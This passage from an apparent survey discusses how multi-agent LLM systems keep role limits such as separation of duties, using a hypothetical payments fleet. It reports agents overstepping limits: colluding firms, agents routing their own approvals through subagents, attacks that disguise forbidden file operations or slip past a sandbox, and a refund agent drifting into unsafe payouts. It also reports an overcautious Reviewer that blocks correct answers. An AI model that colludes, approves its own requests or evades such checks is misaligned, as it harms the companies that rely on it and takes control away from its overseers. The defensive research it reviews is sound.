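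The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One regime had no rules against collusion, and another had a fixed text in the prompt forbidding it. In the monitored regime, a program without a language model checked the firms' output for signs of market division, and a second program imposed penalties. The penalties started with a warning, then rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally to temporary exclusion from the market.

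| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Mean collusion score (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Prohibition in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Monitoring and sanctions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The prohibition had a small average effect, but the direction of the effect varied between pairings. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms. Sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings.

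The fines are based on a deterrence condition, pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that the monitor catches the collusion and a penalty follows, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $300 per round and half the cases lead to a penalty, the expected loss from the penalty has to be at least $600.

The result is strong evidence against relying on a prohibition in the prompt, but weaker evidence for the sanctions. The monitor checked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers computed the collusion score from the same two quantities, so both could have missed firms that restricted output another way. The monitored firms also received a new notice of their status each round, while the prompt prohibition never changed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the reminders.

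This is harder still to apply to the payments fleet. The firms were told to maximise profit, which a fine reduces, but an Approver has no profit to lose. As Ghoroghi notes, sanctions work only if agents value what the institution controls. Sanctions also arrive late. The programs warned, fined or suspended a firm in 81 of the 90 monitored runs, and in those 81 the first penalty took effect around round five on average. Such a delay matters more for payments than for a market, because a company may never recover the money from fraudulent transfers.

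### Checking each message

The next option is to check what an agent writes before the others read it. Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), which Maliha and colleagues published in November 2026, gives each role a contract listing required and prohibited behaviours. When an agent proposes a message, ATC converts it into a vector describing what the message does and computes a score:

E = αD_out + βD_leak + γD_ling + δD_logic

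D_out measures how far the message falls outside the agent's role, and D_leak measures how much it overlaps with other roles. D_ling counts kinds of speech that the role may not use, such as a retriever giving orders, and D_logic counts breaches of the contract. The Greek letters are weights. If the message needs correction, ATC computes the closest version that fits the role, has a model rewrite the message to match it, and scores the new message before the team sees it.

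The hardest test used twelve agents from at least five model families on simulated company workflows with permissions and approvals. An automated judge rated 67.4% of turns as consistent with the agent's role with prompts alone and 93.5% with ATC, which still left roughly one turn in fifteen outside the role.

The researchers then deliberately disrupted the teams. With prompts alone, teams completed 42.5% of tasks when someone asked an agent to do another's job, 39.8% when a correct result passed through an agent with no authority to act on it, and 44.1% when an earlier decision changed late. ATC raised these rates to 70.8%, 68.4% and 72.1%. These figures measure task success rather than violations, and a team could even succeed because an unauthorised agent did the right thing. A company therefore can't use them to estimate how often ATC would stop a forbidden approval.

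The scoring formula can also rank a serious breach of a hard limit below ordinary drift. In the pilot study, which set δ to 0.75, in-role messages scored 0.36 on average and drifted ones 1.47. An otherwise ordinary message with a single contract breach would score about 1.1, less than the average drifted message, even if the breach were the approval of a fraudulent invoice. Because an Approver normally approves invoices, approving invoice 212 would look in role unless the contract covers the invoice's history and ATC has access to it.

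Yang and colleagues tried a stricter check, close to regimentation, by making the Planner fill in a form with no field for a final answer. The Planner never gave a final answer in a first round. Yet a model judging the transcripts still found no real division of labour in 7% to 19% of first rounds, because the Planner could do the whole calculation without stating the result. A form can therefore remove an output while the agent still does the work behind it, but for the payments fleet, the output that moves money is the one that matters.

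### Checking each tool call

Jing's architecture from September 2026 checks tool calls, the step closest to any possible damage. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The gate follows fixed rules and contains no language model. Other gates could also compare the call with the user's original request.

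Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases. The hardest attacks disguised a forbidden operation, for example by writing a protected file's path in an unusual form. Of the 117 such attacks that could run, 98.3% succeeded without protection. A gate that looked for forbidden text cut this to 43.6%, and the full four-part architecture cut it to 30.8%. Adding a sandbox, which makes the operating system restrict what a program can change, reduced it to 7.7%.

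The last drop suggests that separating roles is not enough, since much of the protection came from a sandbox that confines the program regardless of its role as planner or approver. The sandbox also left a gap. When Jing ran attacks against the real one, it blocked an agent from deleting files outside the workspace on the same disk volume, but let it delete a file on another volume without warning.

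The architecture's approvals fit the payments fleet well. An approval covers the exact bytes of the file that will run, and the executor compares them again just before running it. This second check raised the share of blocked tampering and credential attacks from 61.3% to 90.3%. Each approval also works only once. An earlier version that allowed reuse blocked 77.8% of replayed approvals, and the single-use version blocked all of them. For invoice 212, such an approval would cover one payee, account and amount. Changing the account number would invalidate it, and nobody could use it to pay twice.

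Jing leaves collusion between agents out of scope but cites an industry warning that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Suppose the agent that prepared 212 starts a subagent, gets it appointed Approver and tells it to accept. The request passes the gate because the two names differ and the approval is valid. In a fleet that creates its own members, separation of duties therefore needs a rule about who controls the approving agent, as well as a check that the names differ.

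### Building roles into training

Role limits can also shape an agent while it learns. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) presents MOISE+MARL, a framework that connects MOISE+ roles to reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. For each situation, a role lists the allowed actions and a hardness between 0 and 1. At hardness 1, the agent can choose only from the list. At lower values, it can sometimes choose any action, but a penalty discourages it from choosing one outside the list.

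The researchers trained agents in four simulations: a hunt, a shared kitchen, a warehouse and a network under cyberattack. Without role constraints, agents broke the role rules in 7.1% to 12.3% of cases. At hardness 1, which removes the forbidden actions, they never broke the rules, as expected.

Rewards also rose in all four simulations, by 12% to 23%, apparently because the roles greatly reduced fruitless exploration. But the designers had written rules for every situation the agents could meet, which the paper describes as a possible bias. Each agent also had one fixed role, so the experiments don't show what happens when an agent trained as a cook becomes a waiter. Its allowed actions can change immediately, but it still has the habits it learned as a cook.

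### Duties that fall between roles

Tighter role boundaries can make a team less safe. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of models behave less ethically than single models. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, a manager agent and eight coders built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task required a high detection rate and a low cost, but no solution could achieve both.

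Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview built software that caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the software a single agent built. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

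The coders mostly stayed within their assigned modules. They tested the whole system less often than a single agent did, and when they noticed patients at risk, they more often left the problem to someone else. Asking agents to review each other's work, even specifically for safety problems, didn't reliably help.

Naming a safety lead helped much more. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and told it to fix problems in any file. Averaged over the models, all of them Anthropic's, this raised detection by 26 points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks.

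Unlike the ban on collusion, this instruction worked as plain text in a prompt, probably because it asked for something the model would have done anyway when working alone. The coders already had the tools to edit files and held back because the work belonged to someone else. A prompt can remove that restraint more easily than it can make a profit-seeking firm give up profit.

The remedy conflicts with separation of duties, though. A safety lead who may change anything in the payments fleet could both prepare an invoice and approve it. It would be safer to let the lead stop any payment but not make or approve one. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their lead the power to edit, so their work doesn't show whether the power to stop would be enough.

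### What prevention costs

Critics of strict limits object that they get in the way of useful work. The experiments allow a rough check, although they measure different things:

| Enforcement | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Market sanctions (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Total profit 79,829 | Total profit 66,815 |
| Fixed message forms (Yang and colleagues) | At most 2.5% of runs unfinished | 8.0–17.0% unfinished |
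| ATC, twelve-agent team (Maliha and colleagues) | 59.2% of tasks completed, 24.3 seconds | 76.4% completed, 32.4 seconds |
| Tool-call gate and sandbox (Jing) | 100% of harmless tasks completed | 88.9% completed |
| Action limits in training (Soulé and colleagues) | Reward 162–348 | Reward 189–391 |

The objection is right that prevention can reduce performance, but this is often because the controls fit poorly with each other or with the models using them. Jing's system refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, but the policy gate caused none of these refusals. The gate allowed agents to write to a temporary folder that the sandbox had closed. Reorganisation could easily create more such mismatches, for instance if a new agent starts in a folder that only one of the two layers has been configured for. The message forms failed mainly because models used up their attempts filling them in wrongly, and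 the weakest model did so most often. In the market, the rule is partly meant to lower profit.

Yang and colleagues report a more serious problem. Their Reviewer had to approve an answer before the team could submit it, and often refused. When the researchers kept the role prompts but had the software submit every answer anyway, teams using one model corrected 61% of their initially wrong answers, up from 20%. An overcautious Approver could hold up the payments fleet in the same way.

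But wrong answers in that experiment did no harm, and an evaluator that had the solution returned them with a hint. A wrong payment may be impossible to recover. The finding is a good reason to drop approval for work the fleet can redo, such as matching invoices to orders, where a monitor can catch mistakes later, but not to let transfers through unchecked.

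## What reorganisation changes at run time

A fleet can reorganise by moving agents between roles, which changes only the organisation entity, or by rewriting the roles, which changes the specification.

Hübner's (2003) doctoral thesis from São Paulo, *Um modelo de reorganização de sistemas multiagentes*, built a reorganisation process on the independence of roles, plans and norms in MOISE+. That independence makes limits harder to guard, because an edit that grants one permission leaves the roles, groups and plans unchanged.

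### The kinds of reorganisation

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2004), in *Using the MOISE+ for a Cooperative Framework of MAS Reorganisation*, sort reorganisations by how they come about. A predefined change follows a plan made in advance, as when a soccer team agrees before kick-off to switch formation after 30 minutes. A controlled change follows a known process, but nobody knows beforehand when it will happen. One or more agents can run this process from inside the system, or the user can run it from outside. An emergent change has no explicit control, and some agent makes it by its own methods.

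These categories reflect a wider divide in the field. Picard, Hübner and colleagues, in *Reorganisation and Self-organisation in Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast informal, bottom-up self-organisation with the top-down reorganisation of a formal organisation. Language-model fleets do both, and the payments fleet could undergo any of these changes:

| | Change to the entity | Change to the specification |
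|---|---|---|
| Predefined | When 100 invoices are waiting, the Coordinator starts another Preparer | On the last two days of the month, a second set of rules allows four Approvers |
| Controlled | The Coordinator moves a Preparer to approving | The Coordinator, or an engineer at the company, makes Payer and Approver compatible so that one agent can do both jobs |
| Emergent | Idle agents decide for themselves which role to take for each invoice | Agents invent an "Express Payer" and start sending it urgent invoices |

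Designers can test a predefined change before the fleet starts because they know both the old and new arrangements. A controlled change goes through a process, where they can add a check. An emergent change goes through no such process, so only a check at the tools can catch a breach.

It also matters who makes the change. An agent inside the fleet may benefit from it. For example, a Preparer with a long queue would benefit from approving its own invoices. An engineer who runs an optimisation program from outside the fleet doesn't benefit in this way, but the program may have no information about the limits.

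Spawning can create a new position, even though it seems the safest operation because the specification already allows up to three Preparers. The orchestrator often writes the new agent's prompt as well, and Qi and colleagues describe a system whose central manager generates new specialists mid-conversation. If the Coordinator starts an agent with the instruction to prepare invoices and approve the small ones, it has created a position and filled it in a single step. The distinction between entity and specification therefore exists only where software stores the roles separately from the prompts.

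Splitting a job usually changes the specification. To have one agent match invoices to orders and another fill in the payment details, the designers have to break mPrepare into two missions. Two agents will then have prepared invoice 212, so the ban on approving it has to cover both. Some systems restrict splits. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), for instance, forbids a child agent from gaining tools its parent lacked.

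Merging the Payer with the Approver also changes the specification, because the roles are incompatible. An agent that chooses its own role from the designers' list changes only the entity, but an agent that invents a role changes the specification if the fleet accepts that role.

Rewiring changes who sends work to whom. SelfOrg, one of the systems that Qi and colleagues survey, rebuilds this network in every round. In MOISE+, a Preparer may already send messages to the Payer, but the shared plan blocks *paid* until the Approver records *approved*. Many language-model fleets have no such plan separate from the wiring. If the approval step exists only because the Preparer's output goes to the Approver, sending that output straight to the Payer removes the step without changing any rule.

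*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes systems that optimise a team during design from systems that reconfigure it while it works. People have time to inspect a workflow that a program found overnight, but perhaps not one that appears halfway through invoice 212. Qi and colleagues add that systems that change a team's connections or membership typically build a structure for one task, then dissolve it. If the bank rejects a transfer and the invoice comes back a week later, the new team may have no record of who prepared it.

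### Reorganisation in MOISE+

Hübner and colleagues define a good organisation with four sets of behaviour. E contains everything the agents can do in their environment, S what the roles, groups and links allow, F what the shared plans support, and P the behaviours that achieve the organisation's purpose. The system is well organised if at least one behaviour belongs to all four:

E ∩ S ∩ F ∩ P ≠ ∅

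When no available behaviour achieves the organisation's purpose, reorganisation may help if the structure excludes every behaviour that would achieve it, or if the plans don't support it. Reorganisation won't help if the environment makes the purpose impossible.

By this definition, a limit that keeps the organisation from achieving its purpose can count as a fault to repair. Suppose the company wants all 300 invoices paid by midnight and the Approvers can't check them in time. The agents could achieve the purpose but the structure prevents it, so the structure should be changed under this definition. Separation of duties is protected only if the designers include it in P, for example by defining the purpose as "all invoices paid by midnight, and none approved by the agent that prepared it". The definition allows this but doesn't require it.

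The model gives the repair to a reorganisation group, whose roles and plan are themselves written in MOISE+. Any agent that understands the notation can therefore take part. The work has four phases:

1. **Monitoring.** A Monitor has authority over the agents it watches. When it decides that the organisation needs to change, it reports the problem to the OrgManager, for example that the approval queue is too long.
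2. **Design.** The OrgManager invites agents to propose a new organisation. A ReorgExpert, who joins as an outside analyst, must make a proposal. An OrgParticipant, who already works in the organisation and knows it from the inside, may make one.
3. **Selection.** A Selector chooses one proposal. The model leaves the method to each application.
4. **Implementation.** The OrgManager carries out the chosen proposal.

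Each proposal is a plan of changes, a sequence of edits such as adding or removing a role, a mission, an obligation or a group specification. The designer has to decide the order, because if the Payer role is removed before its replacement is added, nobody may pay in the meantime. The plan's focus is the part of the specification it alters, which can be all of it, one group or role, one scheme or mission, or the norms.

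A Historian records every change to the specification and the entity. The OrgManager may change both, and it has authority over every agent because all roles descend from a common root role. In S-Moise+, the OrgManager also enforces the rules it can edit, by checking agents' requests against them.

Hübner and colleagues leave open what happens to an agent's commitments when the new organisation abolishes its role, and they knew of no work on the problem. They also advise programmers to make agents follow the organisation's current rules rather than build the rules into the agents, because the rules may change during an agent's lifetime. Writing the rules into a role prompt goes against this advice. If an agent's prompt permits it to approve payments up to €5,000 and the fleet lowers the limit at noon, the old limit is still in the agent's context.

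### A soccer team that reorganises during the match

Hübner and colleagues tested the model on a simulated team of soccer robots. Nine designer agents proposed changes, each with its own speciality. One always proposed giving the players larger areas of the field, another a formation with three attackers, and another new goals for the players. The monitor started a reorganisation every 24,000 steps, whether or not anything was wrong, so there were five in a match of 120,000 steps.

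The selector learned which proposal to choose by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each choice by trial and error. Its state s was the score and which of the five reorganisations was due. Its action a was to accept one of the nine proposals or change nothing. The reward r was the number of goals the team scored after the change, minus the number it conceded. Each time, the selector updated its estimate Q:

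Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, α sets how fast the estimate moves, and γ = 0.9 is the weight on later rewards. The selector chose at random half the time at first, and less often as it learned. It needed about 480 matches to find a good sequence of reorganisations against a single fixed opponent.

The team showed that agents can run the whole process themselves and get better results from it. But the selector learned only from goals. If the team had kept a rule for another reason, such as sparing the robots' batteries, and a tenth designer had proposed dropping it, the selector would have learned to choose that plan whenever it led to more goals.

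### What would stop a plan that lifts a ban

Since a ban in MOISE+ is only a missing norm, a plan can lift the ban by adding that norm. A single edit obliging Preparers to commit to mPay, the payment mission, would be enough. An edit to the group specification could also make Preparer and Approver compatible.

None of the four phases would necessarily stop such a plan. A Preparer could even propose it, since the OrgManager may invite any agent with a role in the organisation to be an OrgParticipant as well. The focus of a plan doesn't rule this out either, because the designer may choose the norms or the whole specification as the focus. A Selector could reject the plan, but the model doesn't require this. Once the plan is selected, the OrgManager must implement it and has no stated ground for refusing.

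An auditor could at least find the edit later in the Historian's record. But the Historian and OrgManager roles are compatible in the model, so the same agent can change the rules and keep the record of those changes. A company that wants separation of duties should make the two roles incompatible before it uses the model for payments.

Reorganisation could remove even that safeguard, because the reorganisation group is part of the specification. A plan that covers the whole specification could make the roles compatible again, or let a designer select its own proposal. The model has several good places for a check on rule changes, but somebody has to add the check and protect it from later plans.

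### Agents that choose their own roles

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, from March 2026, Victoria Dochkina gave agents much more freedom than the soccer robots had. Her experiments cover more than 25,000 task runs with eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. She compared four main ways of dividing the work:

- **Coordinator:** one agent analyses the task and assigns a role to every other agent, and they work in parallel.
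- **Sequential:** agents work in a fixed order. Each sees the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- **Broadcast:** agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make a final choice.
- **Shared:** agents choose at the same time, using a record of roles from earlier tasks.

The main comparison used 16 agents on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. A separate language model scored the answers from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

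| Model | Sequential, self-chosen roles | Coordinator assigns roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

The agents rarely settled into a fixed role. Over the experiments, groups of eight produced 5,006 different role names, and groups of 64 produced 5,010. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents running on Claude used 115 role names.

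These results are weaker evidence against fixed roles than they look. The Coordinator assigns new roles for every task, so its roles aren't fixed either. The Sequential agents also see each other's finished work, while the Coordinator's agents work in parallel. Dochkina attributes the Sequential agents' advantage to this extra information.

A smaller test with eight agents compared fixed roles with free choice of role. Claude's score rose from 0.574 with fixed roles to 0.594 with free choice, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5, the weaker model, fell from 0.574 to 0.519, a loss of 9.6%. But GLM-5 had also done better with Sequential than with a coordinator, so even a weaker model can benefit from choosing its role if it can see what the others have done.

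### A role as a job and a role as a limit

Dochkina objects to fixed roles because a language model can change jobs without difficulty. That is a good reason not to fix the division of labour, but it makes roles that limit what an agent may do more necessary. A warehouse worker can't easily step in as an accountant and approve an invoice, but any agent in the payments fleet can do so within seconds.

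Designers can separate two meanings of "role": how an agent contributes and what it is accountable for. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* takes its working roles from Belbin's nine team roles, a classification of the ways people contribute to a team, and records accountability in a separate table. A fleet could let its agents change how they contribute while keeping the same agent accountable for payments. But the paper's table assigns accountability to roles, so a newly invented role has no entry until somebody adds one.

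Whether invented role names are dangerous depends on how the designers wrote the limit. A rule that Preparers may not approve doesn't cover an agent that calls itself "Invoice Reconciliation Lead". In MOISE+, the same agent could do nothing, because a role without norms has no permissions. A fleet can therefore let agents use 5,006 names, as long as the payment software ignores them and checks a much shorter list of who may pay.

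Dochkina did include compliance in the measurements, as part of a risk value for each run that also covers errors. Risk makes up 15% of an overall index, alongside quality, relevance to the mission, time and cost. In the pilot, Sequential scored 0.510 on this index and the Coordinator scored 0.478. But the paper doesn't report risk separately, so readers can't tell whether self-chosen roles led to more breaches or fewer. With risk weighted at 15%, a team could also offset compliance failures in the index by working faster and more cheaply.

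The experiment therefore supports letting agents choose their jobs when the models are strong enough and can see finished work. It doesn't test whether agents would stay within a limit on payments. Dochkina proposes that humans approve changes to governance and audit standards, but had not yet tried this in a running system.

### A workflow optimised for coding scores

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how reorganisation affected a safety behaviour. The study used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows by trying variants and keeping those that score well. In the grid, this is a controlled change to the specification from outside.

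AFlow started with a one-step workflow in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from 2024, answered a coding problem. It then improved the workflow over 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. The researchers took the version with the best coding score and tested both that version and the original on 160 requests to write malware. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% in the original to 5.6% in the improved version, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

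The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers independently and added a step to choose among them. Shao and colleagues found that this step could select a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful. In one case, it selected code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message as if it had.

Another possible reason is that the workflow may refuse only if all three attempts do. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, the workflow's refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%, which is close to the observed 5.6%. The attempts were probably not independent, because the test used a setting with little randomness, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a fleet can become less strict in this way even if every agent in it stays the same. If three Approvers examine invoice 212 and the fleet acts on the most complete reply,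 one acceptance can override two refusals.

Adding a safety instruction to the step that chose among the answers helped only a little. Refusals rose to 13.1%, and successful attacks fell to 77.5%.

Refusal is only indirect evidence about role limits. The malware test had no roles or permissions, and no organisational rule forbade the requests, so refusals came from the model's training. Software that blocked a forbidden tool call before the optimisation would still block it afterwards, unless the search could alter that software too. The result applies more directly to limits that depend on an agent's judgement, such as an instruction to reject suspicious invoices.

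Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is more relevant to limits on authority. A customer-service agent kept a memory of past cases and their ratings over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until around round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that shortly before the change, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with success. Its role hadn't changed, but the ratings rewarded it for granting refunds at the company's expense.

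### What the selection rule counts

The soccer selector, AFlow and the refund agent all kept what scored well. Suppose a fleet gives each possible organisation c a score J(c) and chooses the highest. Let K be the organisations that keep a certain limit and B those that break it. The fleet will choose one that breaks the limit whenever

max J(c) for c in B > max J(c) for c in K

Separation of duties takes extra work by design, so a fleet that reorganises for speed is likely to merge the separated roles. For example, if separate agents clear 30 invoices an hour and a merged agent clears 40, the fleet merges them. A penalty for breaking the limit prevents this only if it outweighs the ten extra invoices and the evaluator notices the breach. If the evaluator instead rules out every arrangement that breaks the limit before comparing scores, the size of the gain doesn't matter, but the evaluator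 still has to recognise the breach.

The general definition of self-evolution in Qi and colleagues' survey makes this easy to overlook. They describe an evolving system by its agents, environment, communication protocol, wiring and collaboration policies. Each new version should have an expected score at least as high as the last, with the score balancing aims such as task success and cost. The definition does not list norms separately. A designer could include a limit among the collaboration policies, but evolution may change those too. The survey also covers AgentBreeder, which searches for both capability and safety. Its results show that unsafe behaviour can emerge alongside gains in capability.

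Ge and Guo (2026), in *Roles with Rails*, put hard conditions on the search. Their system, SERO, keeps a pool of roles and learns when to add or remove one. It keeps an edit only if the edit improves the task score and preserves five contracts:

- **Capability:** at least one role remains for each required kind of expertise.
- **Communication:** the active roles can still exchange their work.
- **Validation:** a role that can find errors remains available when the system uses one.
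- **Aggregation:** a protected role produces the final answer.
- **Output protocol:** the answer has the required format.

If an edit fails, SERO restores the previous pool exactly. Ge and Guo compared it with a frozen pool and with random edits on planning problems, questions about tables, and olympiad mathematics and physics. Average scores, in per cent, were:

| Model | Frozen roles | Random edits | SERO |
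|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.12 | 42.67 | 45.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.13 | 55.18 | 66.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.34 | 36.35 | 39.84 |

A hand-designed team scored 40.54 on Qwen3-8B, slightly better than SERO. Still, SERO shows that a fleet can rewrite its roles under hard conditions and outperform one with fixed roles.

None of the five contracts limits authority, however. Each role's card lists its name, prompt, expertise, communication protocol, type and a few settings, but has no field for permissions. In the payments fleet, the validation contract could preserve the Approver role without stopping the Approver from approving its own work. An added "Express Payer" could also satisfy all five contracts. SERO's contracts also tend to help the score. For example, removing the protection of essential roles lowered results by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Separation of duties would often lower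 the score, so it needs a hard condition even more than essential roles do. The designers would have to add that condition and the records needed to check it.

### Habits that outlast a reorganisation

A fleet can also change while its specification and entity stay the same, because agents save what they learn. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies skills, which are procedures that an agent writes down after a task and reuses later. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sends the files out again.

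The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, in alternating blocks of three. It then did three harmless tasks in a new session, keeping only its skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved one in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. Learning improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious ones in 17, so ranking the methods by performance alone would miss the danger.

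Half the training tasks were malicious, which is a severe test. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. But in the two combinations where the researchers varied the number of malicious tasks, three were enough to raise the risk sharply. In the payments fleet, a Preparer that once bypassed approval for an urgent invoice could save the shortcut. Restoring the original specification wouldn't remove it, so a new Preparer could still load it a week later.

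The researchers' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill for risk, removes unsafe steps and retires skills that later cause harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, tries harder to preserve useful steps. They also tested the same machinery with information about usefulness only. On an agent called OpenClaw, the results in the new session were:

| Selection of skills | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
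| No extra controls | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Selecting for usefulness alone cut harm by more than half, so selection for performance doesn't always weaken safety. It can remove unsafe behaviour that also makes an agent worse at its job. But it would favour an unsafe shortcut that pays invoices faster, because the shortcut improves the score. Including risk in the selection cut harm further, but 4% of tasks still ended in harm, which would be far too many for bank transfers. A payments fleet can use scores to choose between organisations and skills, but only among those that have already passed a separate check of the fleet's limits.

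## Who may change the rules: permission, ability and institutional power

A check on the fleet's limits protects payments only as long as the fleet can't rewrite the check. To work out who can rewrite it, a designer has to distinguish ability, permission and institutional power, which ordinary speech doesn't separate. Ability is what an agent can physically bring about. Permission is what the rules let it do without a penalty. Institutional power is the capacity the rules give an agent to change a recognised fact or rule by performing an act. At a wedding, any guest is able to pronounce the couple married, and no law forbids it, but only the registrar has the power to marry them by saying so.

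### Requests that don't count

*A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) distinguishes permission, ability and institutional power in a protocol for floor control. The floor is a temporary, exclusive right to use a shared resource, such as a document that only one person at a time may edit. Subjects request the floor, a chair assigns it, and a server is the only participant that physically handles the resource.

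Every action in this protocol is physically possible at any time. But a subject S has the power to request the floor from a chair C only under certain conditions:

powRequest(S, C) if and only if role_of(S) = subject, role_of(C) = chair, requested(S) = null

The last condition means that S has no request pending. Suppose S has one pending and sends another. S is able to send it, and the rules always permit subjects to ask. But S lacks the power to make a second request, so the chair ignores the message. S gets no sanction, because it did nothing forbidden.

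Power can also exist without permission. If head office forbids a shop manager to order stock in December and the manager signs an order anyway, the supplier can still hold the shop to it, and the manager gets a reprimand. A specification that contains only permissions can record that the manager broke the rule, but not that the order is valid.

### An Approver that can write to the role registry

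Suppose the payments fleet keeps a role registry, a database table listing who holds which role. The Approver records its decisions in the same database, and its credentials happen to let it write to every table. Under the rules, only the Coordinator has the power to appoint a Payer.

| Act | Able | Permitted | Empowered | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Approver suggests agent D as Payer | Yes | Yes | No | D's role stays the same, and nobody is at fault |
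| The Approver writes D into the registry as Payer | Yes | No | No | The entry is void, and the Approver has broken a rule |
| The Coordinator appoints D during a freeze on appointments | Yes | No | Yes | D becomes Payer, and the Coordinator has broken a rule |
| The Coordinator tries to appoint D while the database is down | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing changes |

Whether the Approver's entry is void in practice depends on the payment software. If the software only looks up the caller's name in the registry, D can pay suppliers as soon as the Approver saves the row, regardless of the rules on appointments. If the software accepts only entries with the Coordinator's digital signature, which nobody can produce without the Coordinator's secret key, the Approver's row has no effect.

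Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, would call the Approver's access an illegitimate ability. They model the work as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark what is currently available and each action consumes some tokens and produces others. Agent a can perform action t in state M, written can_M(a, t), if the net assigns t to a and M contains the tokens t needs. A separate institutional state I lists who holds which powers. An ability is illegitimate when can_M(a, t) is true but none of a's powers in I covers t. In their example, a broker who sells goods for an owner goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell them, but can still do so because the broker still has the goods.

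They prove that no edit to the rules can remove such an ability. In their model, the rules only update I, while the available actions depend only on the net and on who can act in it, so the agents can reach the same actions under any set of rules. A company that discovers the Approver's write access has to remove it or make the payment software check signatures, because rewording the rule on appointments won't fix the problem.

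A simpler way to make rules and abilities agree is to give the Approver the power to appoint. Marino and colleagues accept this as a repair only if someone justifies the extra authority independently, because it may simply legalise a design mistake. A fleet that reorganises to reduce its violation count would probably find this fix first, since it takes one edit.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a holder keeps a power it can never use again. For example, a Payer may still hold its power after the company has permanently closed the Payer's bank account. Editing the rules is the right repair here, because it can remove the power.

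In their model, an action updates the institutional state no matter who performs it, so the Approver's edit is marked as illegitimate, but whether D becomes Payer is left open. In Artikis's protocol, a request has no effect if the agent making it lacks the institutional power to do so. A fleet needs software that enforces the same rule for appointments.

### Voting on the rules

Changing a rule is also an act that can fail to count. Kaponis and Pitt (2007), in *Dynamic Specifications in Norm-Governed Open Computational Societies*, let agents modify their own specification under a second specification that governs the changes. Artikis built on this kind of scheme and added rules about who can start a change:

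1. The designers divide the specification into core rules, which always stay in force, and parts that the agents may change. Each changeable part has a set of possible values. In the payments fleet, these could be the number of approvals for a small invoice (one or two), the order of work (oldest or most urgent first) and the maximum number of Preparers (one to six). A choice of values such as (2, oldest first, 3) is one point in the space of possible specifications.
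2. Ordinary work happens at level 0. To change its rules, the agents open a meta-protocol at level 1, which in Artikis's example is a vote. The voting rules may have changeable parts of their own, such as the size of the majority, and a vote at level 2 can change those.
3. A transition protocol leads from each level to the next. It determines which agents have the power to propose a change, who takes part in the vote and in which roles. If an agent without that power makes a proposal, no vote begins.
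4. The top level has no changeable parts. Without such a level, agents could always call a further vote about how to vote.
5. A distance measure restricts the proposals. Artikis treats the specification as a metric space, which means that any two versions of the rules are a definite distance apart, and constrains proposals that go too far. The system also considers how a proposal would affect its performance.

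For the payments fleet, one possible distance is

d = 10 × (change in number of approvals) + 1 × (1 if the order of work changes, otherwise 0) + 1 × (change in maximum Preparers)

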